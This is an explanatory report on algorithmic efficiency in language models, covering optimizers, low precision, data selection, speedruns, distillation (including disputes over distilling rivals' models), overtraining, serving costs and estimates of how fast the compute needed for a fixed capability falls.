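Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. An update to a matrix is a mixture of directions, and a few strong ones usually drown out the rest. Muon keeps the directions and makes their strengths nearly equal. In the notation of linear algebra, it takes the averaged gradient G = UΣVᵀ and replaces it with approximately UVᵀ. Calculating this exactly would be too slow, so Muon rescales the matrix and then applies the same formula five times, changing each strength s to

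3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Directions with strengths 1 and 0.1 both end up at about 0.7. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very fast.

Jordan's team developed Muon for language models in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's documentation, reports that Muon is about 1.5 times as sample-efficient as Adam and takes less than 2% extra time, so the model needs about a third fewer tokens to reach the same loss. That figure is for a model with 124 million parameters, but developers of much larger models have since adopted Muon, including DeepSeek for V4. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refinement that applies Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units that relate tokens to each other. DeepSeek and the developers of two other Chinese models, GLM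 5 and Kimi K3, found that this worked better than the original.

### Low-precision arithmetic

A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or less precisely in 16, 8 or 4. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and move between chips faster. A chip that supports them can also do more operations per second. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit floating point (FP8) as in 16-bit.

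Training adds up a vast number of tiny changes to the parameters, and a number format with few bits can round many of them to zero. Developers therefore use few bits for the large matrix multiplications but keep the running totals and the master copy of the parameters in more bits. They also scale blocks of numbers to fit the narrow range of the smaller format. DeepSeek used FP8, an 8-bit format, for most of the multiplications in training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. In tests on smaller models, the company found that this changed the loss by less than 0.25%.

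Each halving of numerical precision is becoming harder to turn into savings. In V4, DeepSeek stores most of the expert parameters in 4 bits, after a post-training stage that adapts the model to the lower precision. But current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so the change saves memory but not computing time. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do these operations a third more efficiently. Low precision doesn't reduce the number of FLOP, and a forecaster who counts it as both better hardware and better algorithms would be counting the same gain twice.

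### Choosing the data

Better text can replace a larger amount of worse text. For T5, Google took a month of web pages and removed duplicates, fragments and pages with offensive words, which cut 6.1 terabytes of English text to 745 gigabytes. A model trained on the filtered text did better on every test than one trained on the unfiltered text, for example scoring 71.4 against 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. A model trained on just 17 gigabytes of text from pages that Reddit users had recommended did about as well as the one trained on 745.

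How much a dataset helps depends on the test. Training on Wikipedia and books raised the SuperGLUE score to 73.2, but almost all of the gain came from one reading test, where the share of fully correct answers doubled from 26% to 51%. Many of that test's passages come from fiction, as did many of the books, so the model had in effect practiced for that test. The researchers called the result "unsurprising but also unsatisfying". Developers now also use strong models to filter the data or write some of it, which makes data selection hard to distinguish from distillation.

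### Methods in combination

DeepSeek-V3 combined most of these methods. It has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with multi-token prediction and FP8. The 6ND rule gives a training compute of 3.3e24 FLOP. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model Meta released five months earlier, took 3.8e25 FLOP and scored almost the same on MMLU (88.6%, compared with 88.5% for DeepSeek-V3).

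The mixture-of-experts estimate of 2 to 3 times is too small to explain a compute gap of more than 11 times, so some of the gap must come from other differences, such as the training data. DeepSeek also used one of its reasoning models to help train V3 after pretraining. Without a controlled comparison, nobody outside the two companies can tell how much each difference contributed.

V4 kept V3's multi-token prediction and, with small changes, its mixture-of-experts design. It added new connections between layers, a form of attention that needs less compute on long texts, and the Muon optimizer. The smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5e24 FLOP. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2, an extended version of V3, on most benchmarks. V3.2 took at least 3.3e24 FLOP, so V4-Flash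 used at least 24% less compute, though it trained on more than twice as much text.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is much better controlled than comparisons between companies' models, which mix up many changes at once. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model until its loss on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web text, is 3.28 or lower. They may change almost anything except the data, and they must repeat the run often enough to show that the result isn't luck. The starting point was Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes.

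By January 2025 the record was under 3 minutes. These were the five largest steps:

| Change | Time before, minutes | Time after, minutes | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better learning rate, new way of encoding word positions | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| Muon | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| Changes to activation function, attention and starting values | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| Shortcuts between layers, limits on extreme outputs | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32 |
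| Longer passages with a more efficient attention program | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43 |

Together these made training about 5 times faster, and 14 smaller records made it another 3 times faster. Most of the gain came from the model learning more per token. It needed 10 billion tokens at the start and 0.73 billion in early 2025, a 14-fold drop, close to the 15-fold drop in training time.

Progress then slowed. The evaluation group METR (2026) counted 77 records up to March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes. That was 31 times as fast as the start, but speed had only doubled in the 14 months since January 2025. When METR sorted the records by originality, imported techniques accounted for a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0-fold, and ideas that began in the speedrun for 1.6-fold. The contest therefore mostly measured how fast contestants could apply what the field already knew,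 and its early pace is weak evidence of how fast researchers discover things. METR cites two analyses going back to GPT-2's original training in 2019, which both put the gain in FLOP efficiency at only about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

Further improvements now take a lot of work for small gains. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas in spring 2026, most of which made things worse. One small change to attention let them cut the run from 1,440 scheduled steps to 1,410, which lowered the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds. Several of the newer optimizers they tried failed because they need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, so they might still help in longer runs.

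AI agents have started to do some of this search. In a separate contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The better one cut the human record of 2,990 steps by 2%, to 2,930. In June, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds in the main contest.

Some of the early gains carried over to a larger model. In October 2024, when the small model trained about 3.5 times as fast as at the start, the same recipe matched a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters for $233. Karpathy's baseline cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. This result doesn't establish whether such gains grow or shrink at the scale of today's largest runs.

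### nanochat

Karpathy's nanochat project sets a different target, the full-sized GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge. Contestants may change the data as well as the method. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours (quoted in Willison, 2026). In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600, or about 2.5 per year.

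In February, FP8 and a slightly deeper model brought training time down to 2.91 hours, and a larger batch size then cut it to 2.76. In March, a switch to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, cut it to 2.02 hours, by far the largest single gain since January. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* gives a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly price.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code tuned to the chips, and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses, though the effect of ClimbMix makes a large role for data believable. If they are about right, everything except hardware contributed a factor of 100 in seven years, or about 1.9 times a year. That is well below Sevilla's figure of 3 times a year for language models, even though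 the target is seven years old and today's developers know exactly how to reach it.

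## How do researchers make models cheaper to run?

A larger model costs more each time someone uses it, so developers can cut running costs by getting the same performance from a smaller one, mainly through distillation or longer training. Other methods keep the model the same size but make better use of the chips that run it.

### Distillation

In ordinary training, a model learns from the one token that actually came next at each position in the text. A trained larger model can provide more information because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of this larger "teacher".

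*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explained why the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are useful. An image classifier given a photo of a BMW may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but that is still many times higher than the probability it assigns "carrot". The label "BMW" alone contains no information about which things resemble each other.

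Probabilities this small barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues made them larger. A network first gives each option i a raw score z_i and then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. With scores of 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the student can now learn something from the second and third options. It minimizes a weighted average of two losses:

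(1 − λ) × [−ln q(correct answer)] + λ × T² × [−Σ_i p_i ln q_i]

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The first part is the ordinary loss, at T = 1. The second part measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, with both at the higher temperature. Raising the temperature weakens the second part's effect on the parameters by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² restores it.

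In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When the small network was trained to imitate the large one's outputs, a method called distillation, it made 74. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network was originally trained with no protection against memorizing its training data.

In a simpler form of distillation, the teacher writes text, such as worked solutions to problems, and the student trains on it by ordinary next-token prediction. The student gets only the token the teacher chose at each position, so it learns less per token. But this form requires only the teacher's output, so a developer can use it on a rival's model.

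*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known early example from language models. It halved the number of layers in Google's BERT, which cut the model from 110 million parameters to 66 million. The smaller model ran about 60% faster and scored 77.0 on the GLUE language tests, or 97% of BERT's 79.5. That percentage makes the loss look smaller than it is, since ELMo, an older and weaker model, scored 68.7, which is 86% of BERT's score. On one of the harder tests, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, DistilBERT scored 59.9 and BERT scored 69.3.

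DistilBERT also started with a copy of every second layer of BERT. When Sanh and colleagues started it from random values instead, its score dropped by 3.7 points, more than the 3.0 it lost when trained without the teacher's probabilities. Training DistilBERT took about 720 GPU-hours, compared with about 25,000 for RoBERTa on the same type of chip, but the 720 excludes the GPU-hours used to train BERT.

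### Who pays for the teacher?

The largest controlled study of distillation in pretraining is Apple's *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. A better teacher improves the student up to a point, but beyond it the student can no longer imitate the teacher well and performs worse, an effect called the capacity gap.

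The full compute cost of a distilled model has three parts. With N_S and D_S for the student's parameters and tokens, and N_T and D_T for the teacher's, it is approximately

6 × N_S × D_S (training the student) + 2 × N_T × D_S (running the teacher on the student's data) + 6 × N_T × D_T (training the teacher)

Suppose a student model with 8 billion parameters learns from a teacher the size of Llama 3 70B, which took 6.3e24 FLOP to train. The student needs 1 trillion tokens to reach a loss that ordinary training would reach with 10 trillion tokens, or 4.8e23 FLOP. These token counts are only for illustration.

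| Compute included | Total FLOP | Apparent efficiency gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the student | 4.8e22 | 10 times |
| Also running the teacher | 1.9e23 | 2.6 times |
| Also a tenth of the teacher's training | 8.2e23 | 0.6 times |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 6.5e24 | 0.07 times |

Counting only the student's compute would show a tenfold efficiency gain, although most of the compute went into training the teacher during an earlier tick. Which row is right depends on the question. If the teacher is already a successful product, the second row is a fair measure of the compute needed for one more small model. A forecaster who wants to know how far efficiency could replace large training runs has to count the teacher's compute too.

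Busbridge and colleagues found that when a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives a better student than distillation for the same total compute. Distillation is more efficient only when the teacher already exists or has other uses. Even then, ordinary training catches up with enough data and compute, though this takes longer for larger students.

Post-training shows a similar pattern. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy distillation from an outside teacher generally did worse than reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, for the same compute. This is surprising because in on-policy distillation the teacher scores every token of the student's answers, while reinforcement learning may give only a single reward for a whole answer. On a programming test, reinforcement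 learning reached 46.4%, while distillation from a 32-billion-parameter model peaked at 28.7% after using over 100 times as much compute.

Distillation worked far better when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The student then matched its teacher in mathematics with a fiftieth of the compute that reinforcement learning had used. But this increases total compute, since the developer must first train the teacher, which is already the model it wants. The method does save compute when a developer trains separate specialists and combines them. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist in mathematics and one in programming, then distilled both into a single model. Including the specialists' training, this took 42% less compute than using reinforcement learning on both subjects together. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company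 Moonshot, use this kind of distillation.

### Distilling rivals' models

A developer that distills someone else's model avoids the cost of training the teacher. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar conduct, and Anthropic separately attributed campaigns to seven China-based labs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless and said that American companies use distillation too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Anthropic agrees that distillation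 is a common and legitimate method, but objects to competitors using Claude for it without permission.

Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. That is plausible, but EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed. The amount of text suggests distillation mattered mainly in post-training. At 3,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would come to about 50 billion tokens, or 0.15% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. A dataset of that size can't replace pretraining, but it could be very useful for teaching a model to program or use software tools.

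Distillation also hasn't removed the need for chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese documents and reports that developers use the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways as US limits on chip exports tighten. But The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

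### Training small models for longer

A developer can also get a good small model without a teacher by training it on more data. The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Training a model beyond that ratio is called overtraining.

The table uses the corrected Chinchilla formula to compare three models with the same loss, about 1.97. Total compute is 6ND for training plus 2N for every token the model processes in use.

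| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Total after 1 trillion tokens of use | After 10 trillion | After 100 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9e23 | 7.3e23 | 2.0e24 | 1.5e25 |
| 30 billion | 5 trillion | 9.0e23 | 9.6e23 | 1.5e24 | 6.9e24 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 2.0e24 | 2.0e24 | 2.4e24 | 6.0e24 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is cheapest for light use. The 30-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper after about 4 trillion tokens of use, and the 20-billion-parameter model after about 53 trillion. The savings run out quickly below that size. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not reach this loss with any amount of data. The last row is less certain than the others because its ratio of about 800 tokens per parameter is far from the formula's optimal ratio.

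Overtraining distorts efficiency estimates in the opposite direction from distillation. The 30-billion-parameter model takes 1.5 times as much training compute as the 70-billion-parameter one to reach the same loss, so a study of training compute would show a fall in efficiency, while a study of running costs would show a gain of 2.3 times. Developers have increasingly overtrained their models since 2022, so the two kinds of study are unlikely to agree.

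### Memory and serving methods

The time a model takes to write text often depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. To produce each token, the chips have to read all the active parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, and at that speed reading all the parameters once takes about 42 milliseconds. Providers process many users' requests together so that each read serves all of them.

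Quantization means storing the parameters in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 35 gigabytes, and a pass takes about 10 milliseconds. Storing V4's expert parameters in 4 bits can therefore make V4 cheaper to run, even though current chips do the arithmetic no faster. Rounding the parameters reduces accuracy somewhat, and generally reduces it more at fewer bits.

The chips also store and read the attention cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. In Llama 3 70B, each token adds about 0.33 megabytes at 16 bits, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 gigabytes. That is an eighth of what it would otherwise need, because Meta made groups of eight attention heads share their cached results. DeepSeek compresses the cache instead. With smaller caches, a provider can serve more users on each chip.

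Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to predict the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the predictions in one pass, which takes little longer than producing a single token because it reads the parameters only once. It keeps the predictions up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. If the small model predicts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass on average. With the right acceptance rule, the output has exactly the same probability distribution as it would if the large model ran alone. The method uses more FLOP because the large model also processes predictions that it rejects, so a FLOP count would not show the benefit.

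### Why models shrank after GPT-4

OpenAI's largest models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. In December 2024, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI argued that this trend had reversed and that the leading models were about a tenth of GPT-4's size. He estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

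Neither company publishes these numbers, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. The original GPT-4 cost $60, and its successor GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and ran at no more than 55 tokens per second. Erdil used a model of serving costs to estimate that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though he thought the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Models of known size supported the general conclusion. Llama 3.3, for example, has 70 billion parameters and did better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

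Erdil gave four reasons for the change. The surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 made running costs more important and gave developers a reason to overtrain and distill. The switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's also favored smaller models. Reasoning methods did too, since a model that writes ten hidden tokens for each visible one has to be fast and cheap. Finally, developers had begun to use compute to generate training data, which let them train with more compute without making the model larger.

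The evidence for distillation is weaker than the evidence for the other causes. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled from larger models. But Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, because the switch to Chinchilla scaling could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that model sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

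Models seem to have stopped shrinking. According to the AI analyst Alan D. Thompson, xAI's CEO said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters and Grok 5 has 6 trillion. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. It's less clear whether most of the next generation was larger than GPT-4. Guesses in the forum thread *My picture of the present in AI*, based on the memory of each company's chips, put Claude Opus 4 at about 3 trillion parameters but GPT-5 at only 300 to 900 billion.

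Other methods give very different answers. The AI researcher Bojie Li estimated model sizes from how many obscure facts each model could recall, and got 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. After correcting scoring problems and ambiguous questions in that work, Benjamin and Lawrence got 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7, but they consider even these figures unreliable. Erdil's second prediction extends to about 2028 and looks right so far. Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) estimates that the largest models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021.

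A model's total size is also becoming a poor guide to its running costs. *The LLM Parameter Lie* (2026) reports, based on leaked details, that GPT-4 used about 280 billion of its parameters for each token. V4-Pro is almost as large in total but uses only 49 billion, so it needs less than a fifth as much compute per token.

### The price of a fixed capability

These methods, together with competition and better hardware, have made a given level of performance much cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and various levels of performance, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch was unsure whether they would last.

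Price per token can be misleading, because newer models often write far more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used by the lowest price available at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They left out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, and fitted the rest to

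log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (time)

with scores converted to log-odds. β₂ shows how fast the cost falls when the score stays the same. To reduce the effect of competition on the estimate, they repeated the fit with only open-weight models. Any company can run these, so their prices should stay close to the cost of serving them. Then they adjusted for cheaper hardware.

| Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond (science) | Mock AIME (mathematics) |
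| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 times | 4.7 times |
| Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% confidence interval for the adjusted figure | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.4 to 7.9 |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress makes a fixed capability about 3 times cheaper to run each year. Their adjustment for hardware is slightly too large because they assume hardware costs fall 30% a year. In the source they cite, performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which means costs fall only 23%. Correcting this gives estimates of about 3.5 and 3.6 times cheaper each year.

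The choice of models makes a much bigger difference. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the open-weight models, the adjusted rate fell to 1.9 in mathematics and 0.85 in science, so cost did not fall on the science test. They argue that the restricted sample is more relevant because buyers look for the cheapest model that is good enough. That is reasonable, but it means the figure of 3 times a year describes the best available offers rather than typical models.

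How fast costs fall also depends on the level of performance. Before any adjustment for hardware or competition, the cost of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. New capabilities are often expensive at first, and distillation may be part of the reason they get cheaper so quickly.

Algorithmic progress in this sense includes overtraining and distillation, so developers achieved some of the 3-fold gain by spending more on training. The gain therefore shouldn't go into a formula for the effective compute of training runs without adjustment. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this estimate half the weight in its combined figure for efficiency progress. That weight is reasonable for estimating how many copies of a model a company could run, but less reasonable for predicting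 how good the next model will be.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model of the day on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger or produced more text. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the high cost of any particular task is temporary, since the price of a capability falls quickly once some model has it. If prices fell at the 5.3-fold annual rate for science questions, work that costs $100 today would cost about $19 in a year and $3.60 in two.

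Prices in 2026 have moved in both directions. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020, or about 2.9-fold a year. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. These rates are slower than Gundlach's partly because the models in each tier get better over time. In *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, Tunguz (2026) found that OpenAI's flagship prices had started to rise again after earlier cuts, budget models had also become more expensive, and Google's prices were tripling each year. In August, PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks.

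List prices can rise while a fixed capability gets cheaper, because each new flagship is a better product. But if companies sold earlier models below cost, as Tunguz suspects, investors' money rather than efficiency explains some of the earlier fall in prices. Such subsidies distort the prices of open-weight models less, which is another reason to prefer the 3-fold estimate to the larger ones.

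## How much less compute does the same prediction accuracy need each year?

Most forecasts use the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy, because counting FLOP avoids the distortions in prices. The usual estimate is that this compute halves about every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year.

### Retraining image classifiers

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) examines how much compute newer networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. To match it, a network had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. Hernandez and Brown trained the newer networks, mostly from public code, and counted the compute each one used to reach that accuracy.

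EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, from 2012, to reach the same accuracy. It took 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many FLOP. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of 1.7 each year.

The measured gain depends on small choices about training. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for the newer networks' learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. This hardly changed the networks' final accuracy, but it often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4.

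The choice of target can matter even more. A second, higher target gave almost the same rate, with compute halving every 17 months. But in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.7 months for 88%. The rate also varied by task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold efficiency gain in three years.

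A fixed target also misses any progress made before the first model reaches it. Hernandez and Brown thought this missed progress was often greater than the measured progress and might amount to a factor of 100 or more. They suggested using scaling laws to estimate how much compute an older type of model would have needed to match a newer one.

### A scaling law that includes time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this idea to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and could use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. Each had a reported loss on one of three standard test sets, two made from Wikipedia articles and one called Penn Treebank. The main analysis used at most three models per paper.

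They started from the Chinchilla formula, in which loss depends on parameters N and training data D, and replaced both with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. If g_D is 0.7, a model trained a year later on the same amount of text does as well as if it had been trained on twice as much. Ho and colleagues set E, the loss that no amount of compute removes, to zero in their main fit because they could not estimate it reliably from their data.

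Compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is 6ND × e^((g_N + g_D) × t). The compute needed for a given loss halves when the exponent reaches ln 2, which gives

halving time = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

The fit estimates how fast each of the two terms in the loss shrinks per year. Dividing that rate by the term's exponent gives the corresponding growth rate. The table shows this calculation for the March 2024 preprint and for the later version published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

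| | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly shrinkage of the parameter term | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| Parameter exponent α | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Growth rate g_N | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Yearly shrinkage of the data term | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Data exponent β | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Growth rate g_D | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| Halving time | 8.7 months | 6.6 months |
| Efficiency gain per year | 2.6 times | 3.5 times |

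The halving times that Ho and colleagues report for this formula, 8.4 and 6.1 months, differ slightly from what the formula gives because they are medians over many random resamplings of the data. Most of the change between versions comes from the data exponent, which fell from 0.040 to 0.030. Because the formula divides by this small number, a tiny change in it makes a large difference to the result.

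Both versions attribute nearly all the progress to better use of data and almost none to better use of parameters. This split is unreliable. In the resampled fits, whenever one yearly term came out higher, the other came out lower, and neither was statistically significant on its own, although their combined effect was. The formula also can't distinguish better training methods from better text.

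### Why the interval widened

The preprint's abstract gives a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Ho and colleagues kept the 8 months in the NeurIPS abstract but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The uncertainty grew by more than the two ranges suggest, since a 90% interval is normally narrower than a 95% one. The next table uses only 95% intervals.

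| Halving time in months | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

The interval changed mainly because the preprint's abstract reports the row for the preferred formula alone, while the NeurIPS abstract reports the row for the pool.

Ho and colleagues also changed which fits they pooled. They had tried about 90 combinations of a formula and a penalty that keeps the fitted constants small. For the preprint they pooled the ten that predicted best, which included several versions of the same formula. For NeurIPS they pooled one version of each formula, to better represent how much results differ between formulas. They also corrected errors in the data, which moved the estimates but kept them well within the original uncertainty. So most of the interval's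 extra width reflects doubt about which formula is right, which the preprint's headline interval had left out.

The new interval is too wide to be much use for forecasting. With a halving time of 22 months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.5 each year, and with one of 2 months, it falls by a factor of 64. Ho and colleagues are skeptical of the fast end.

More careful fitting would not have settled which formula is right, because the best ones predict almost equally well. The researchers tested each formula by leaving out a model, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the loss of the missing model. In the preprint, the best formulas had errors of about 0.049. A formula with no efficiency progress had an error of 0.063, only about 30% higher, so knowing a model's publication date improves the prediction fairly little once the formula accounts for the model's size and data.

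The estimate also depends on how training data is counted. The main analysis counts the size of the dataset, regardless of how many passes the model made through it. Counting every token processed, including repeats, cut the preferred formula's halving time from 6.1 months to 3.0, which would be a 16-fold gain each year. Ho and colleagues had good reason to distrust that version, because some papers trained on the same text 100 to 1,000 times, and each further pass over the same text improves a model less. Discounting the repeats raised the halving time only to 3.4 months. It rose to 5.8 months when they also included models with an unknown number of passes and assumed one pass for each.

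### How much came from compute?

Ho and colleagues also used their formula to divide past progress between compute and algorithms. The effect of one factor can depend on how far the others have already reduced the loss, so the effects can't simply be added up. They instead used Shapley values, a method from game theory that changes the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and takes each factor's average effect as its share.

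One of their pairs consists of GPT-3 and a 2018 language model by Baevski and Auli. Both are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The older model had 247 million parameters and trained on a dataset of 103 million tokens. GPT-3 came out about 20 months later, with about 700 times as many parameters and 2,900 times as much training text. The published constants allow a rough reconstruction if the parameter and data terms each contributed 1.5 to the older model's loss.

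The extra parameters reduce the parameter term from 1.5 to 0.87, a drop of 0.63 whatever order the factors are applied in. Extra data and efficiency both act on the data term, so the size of each one's reduction depends on which is applied first. If the extra data comes first, it removes 0.32 and efficiency then removes 0.07. If efficiency comes first, it removes 0.09 and the extra data then removes 0.30.

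| Factor | Average reduction in loss | Share | Share reported by Ho and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More parameters | 0.63 | 62% | 63% |
| More data | 0.31 | 30% | 30% |
| Better use of data | 0.08 | 8% | 7% |

More parameters and more data together count as more compute, so compute accounts for about 93% of the improvement. The split varies a lot between pairs of models. Between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, both older designs that read text one word at a time, algorithms account for 44%. Epoch AI summarizes the overall result as 60 to 95% from compute and data and 5 to 40% from algorithms.

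A small share for algorithms can reflect fast growth in compute rather than slow algorithmic progress. GPT-3's parameters multiplied by its dataset size were 2 million times the older model's, after only 20 months. Besiroglu told MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, that algorithms had probably improved at a roughly constant rate and only looked less important because compute had grown so much.

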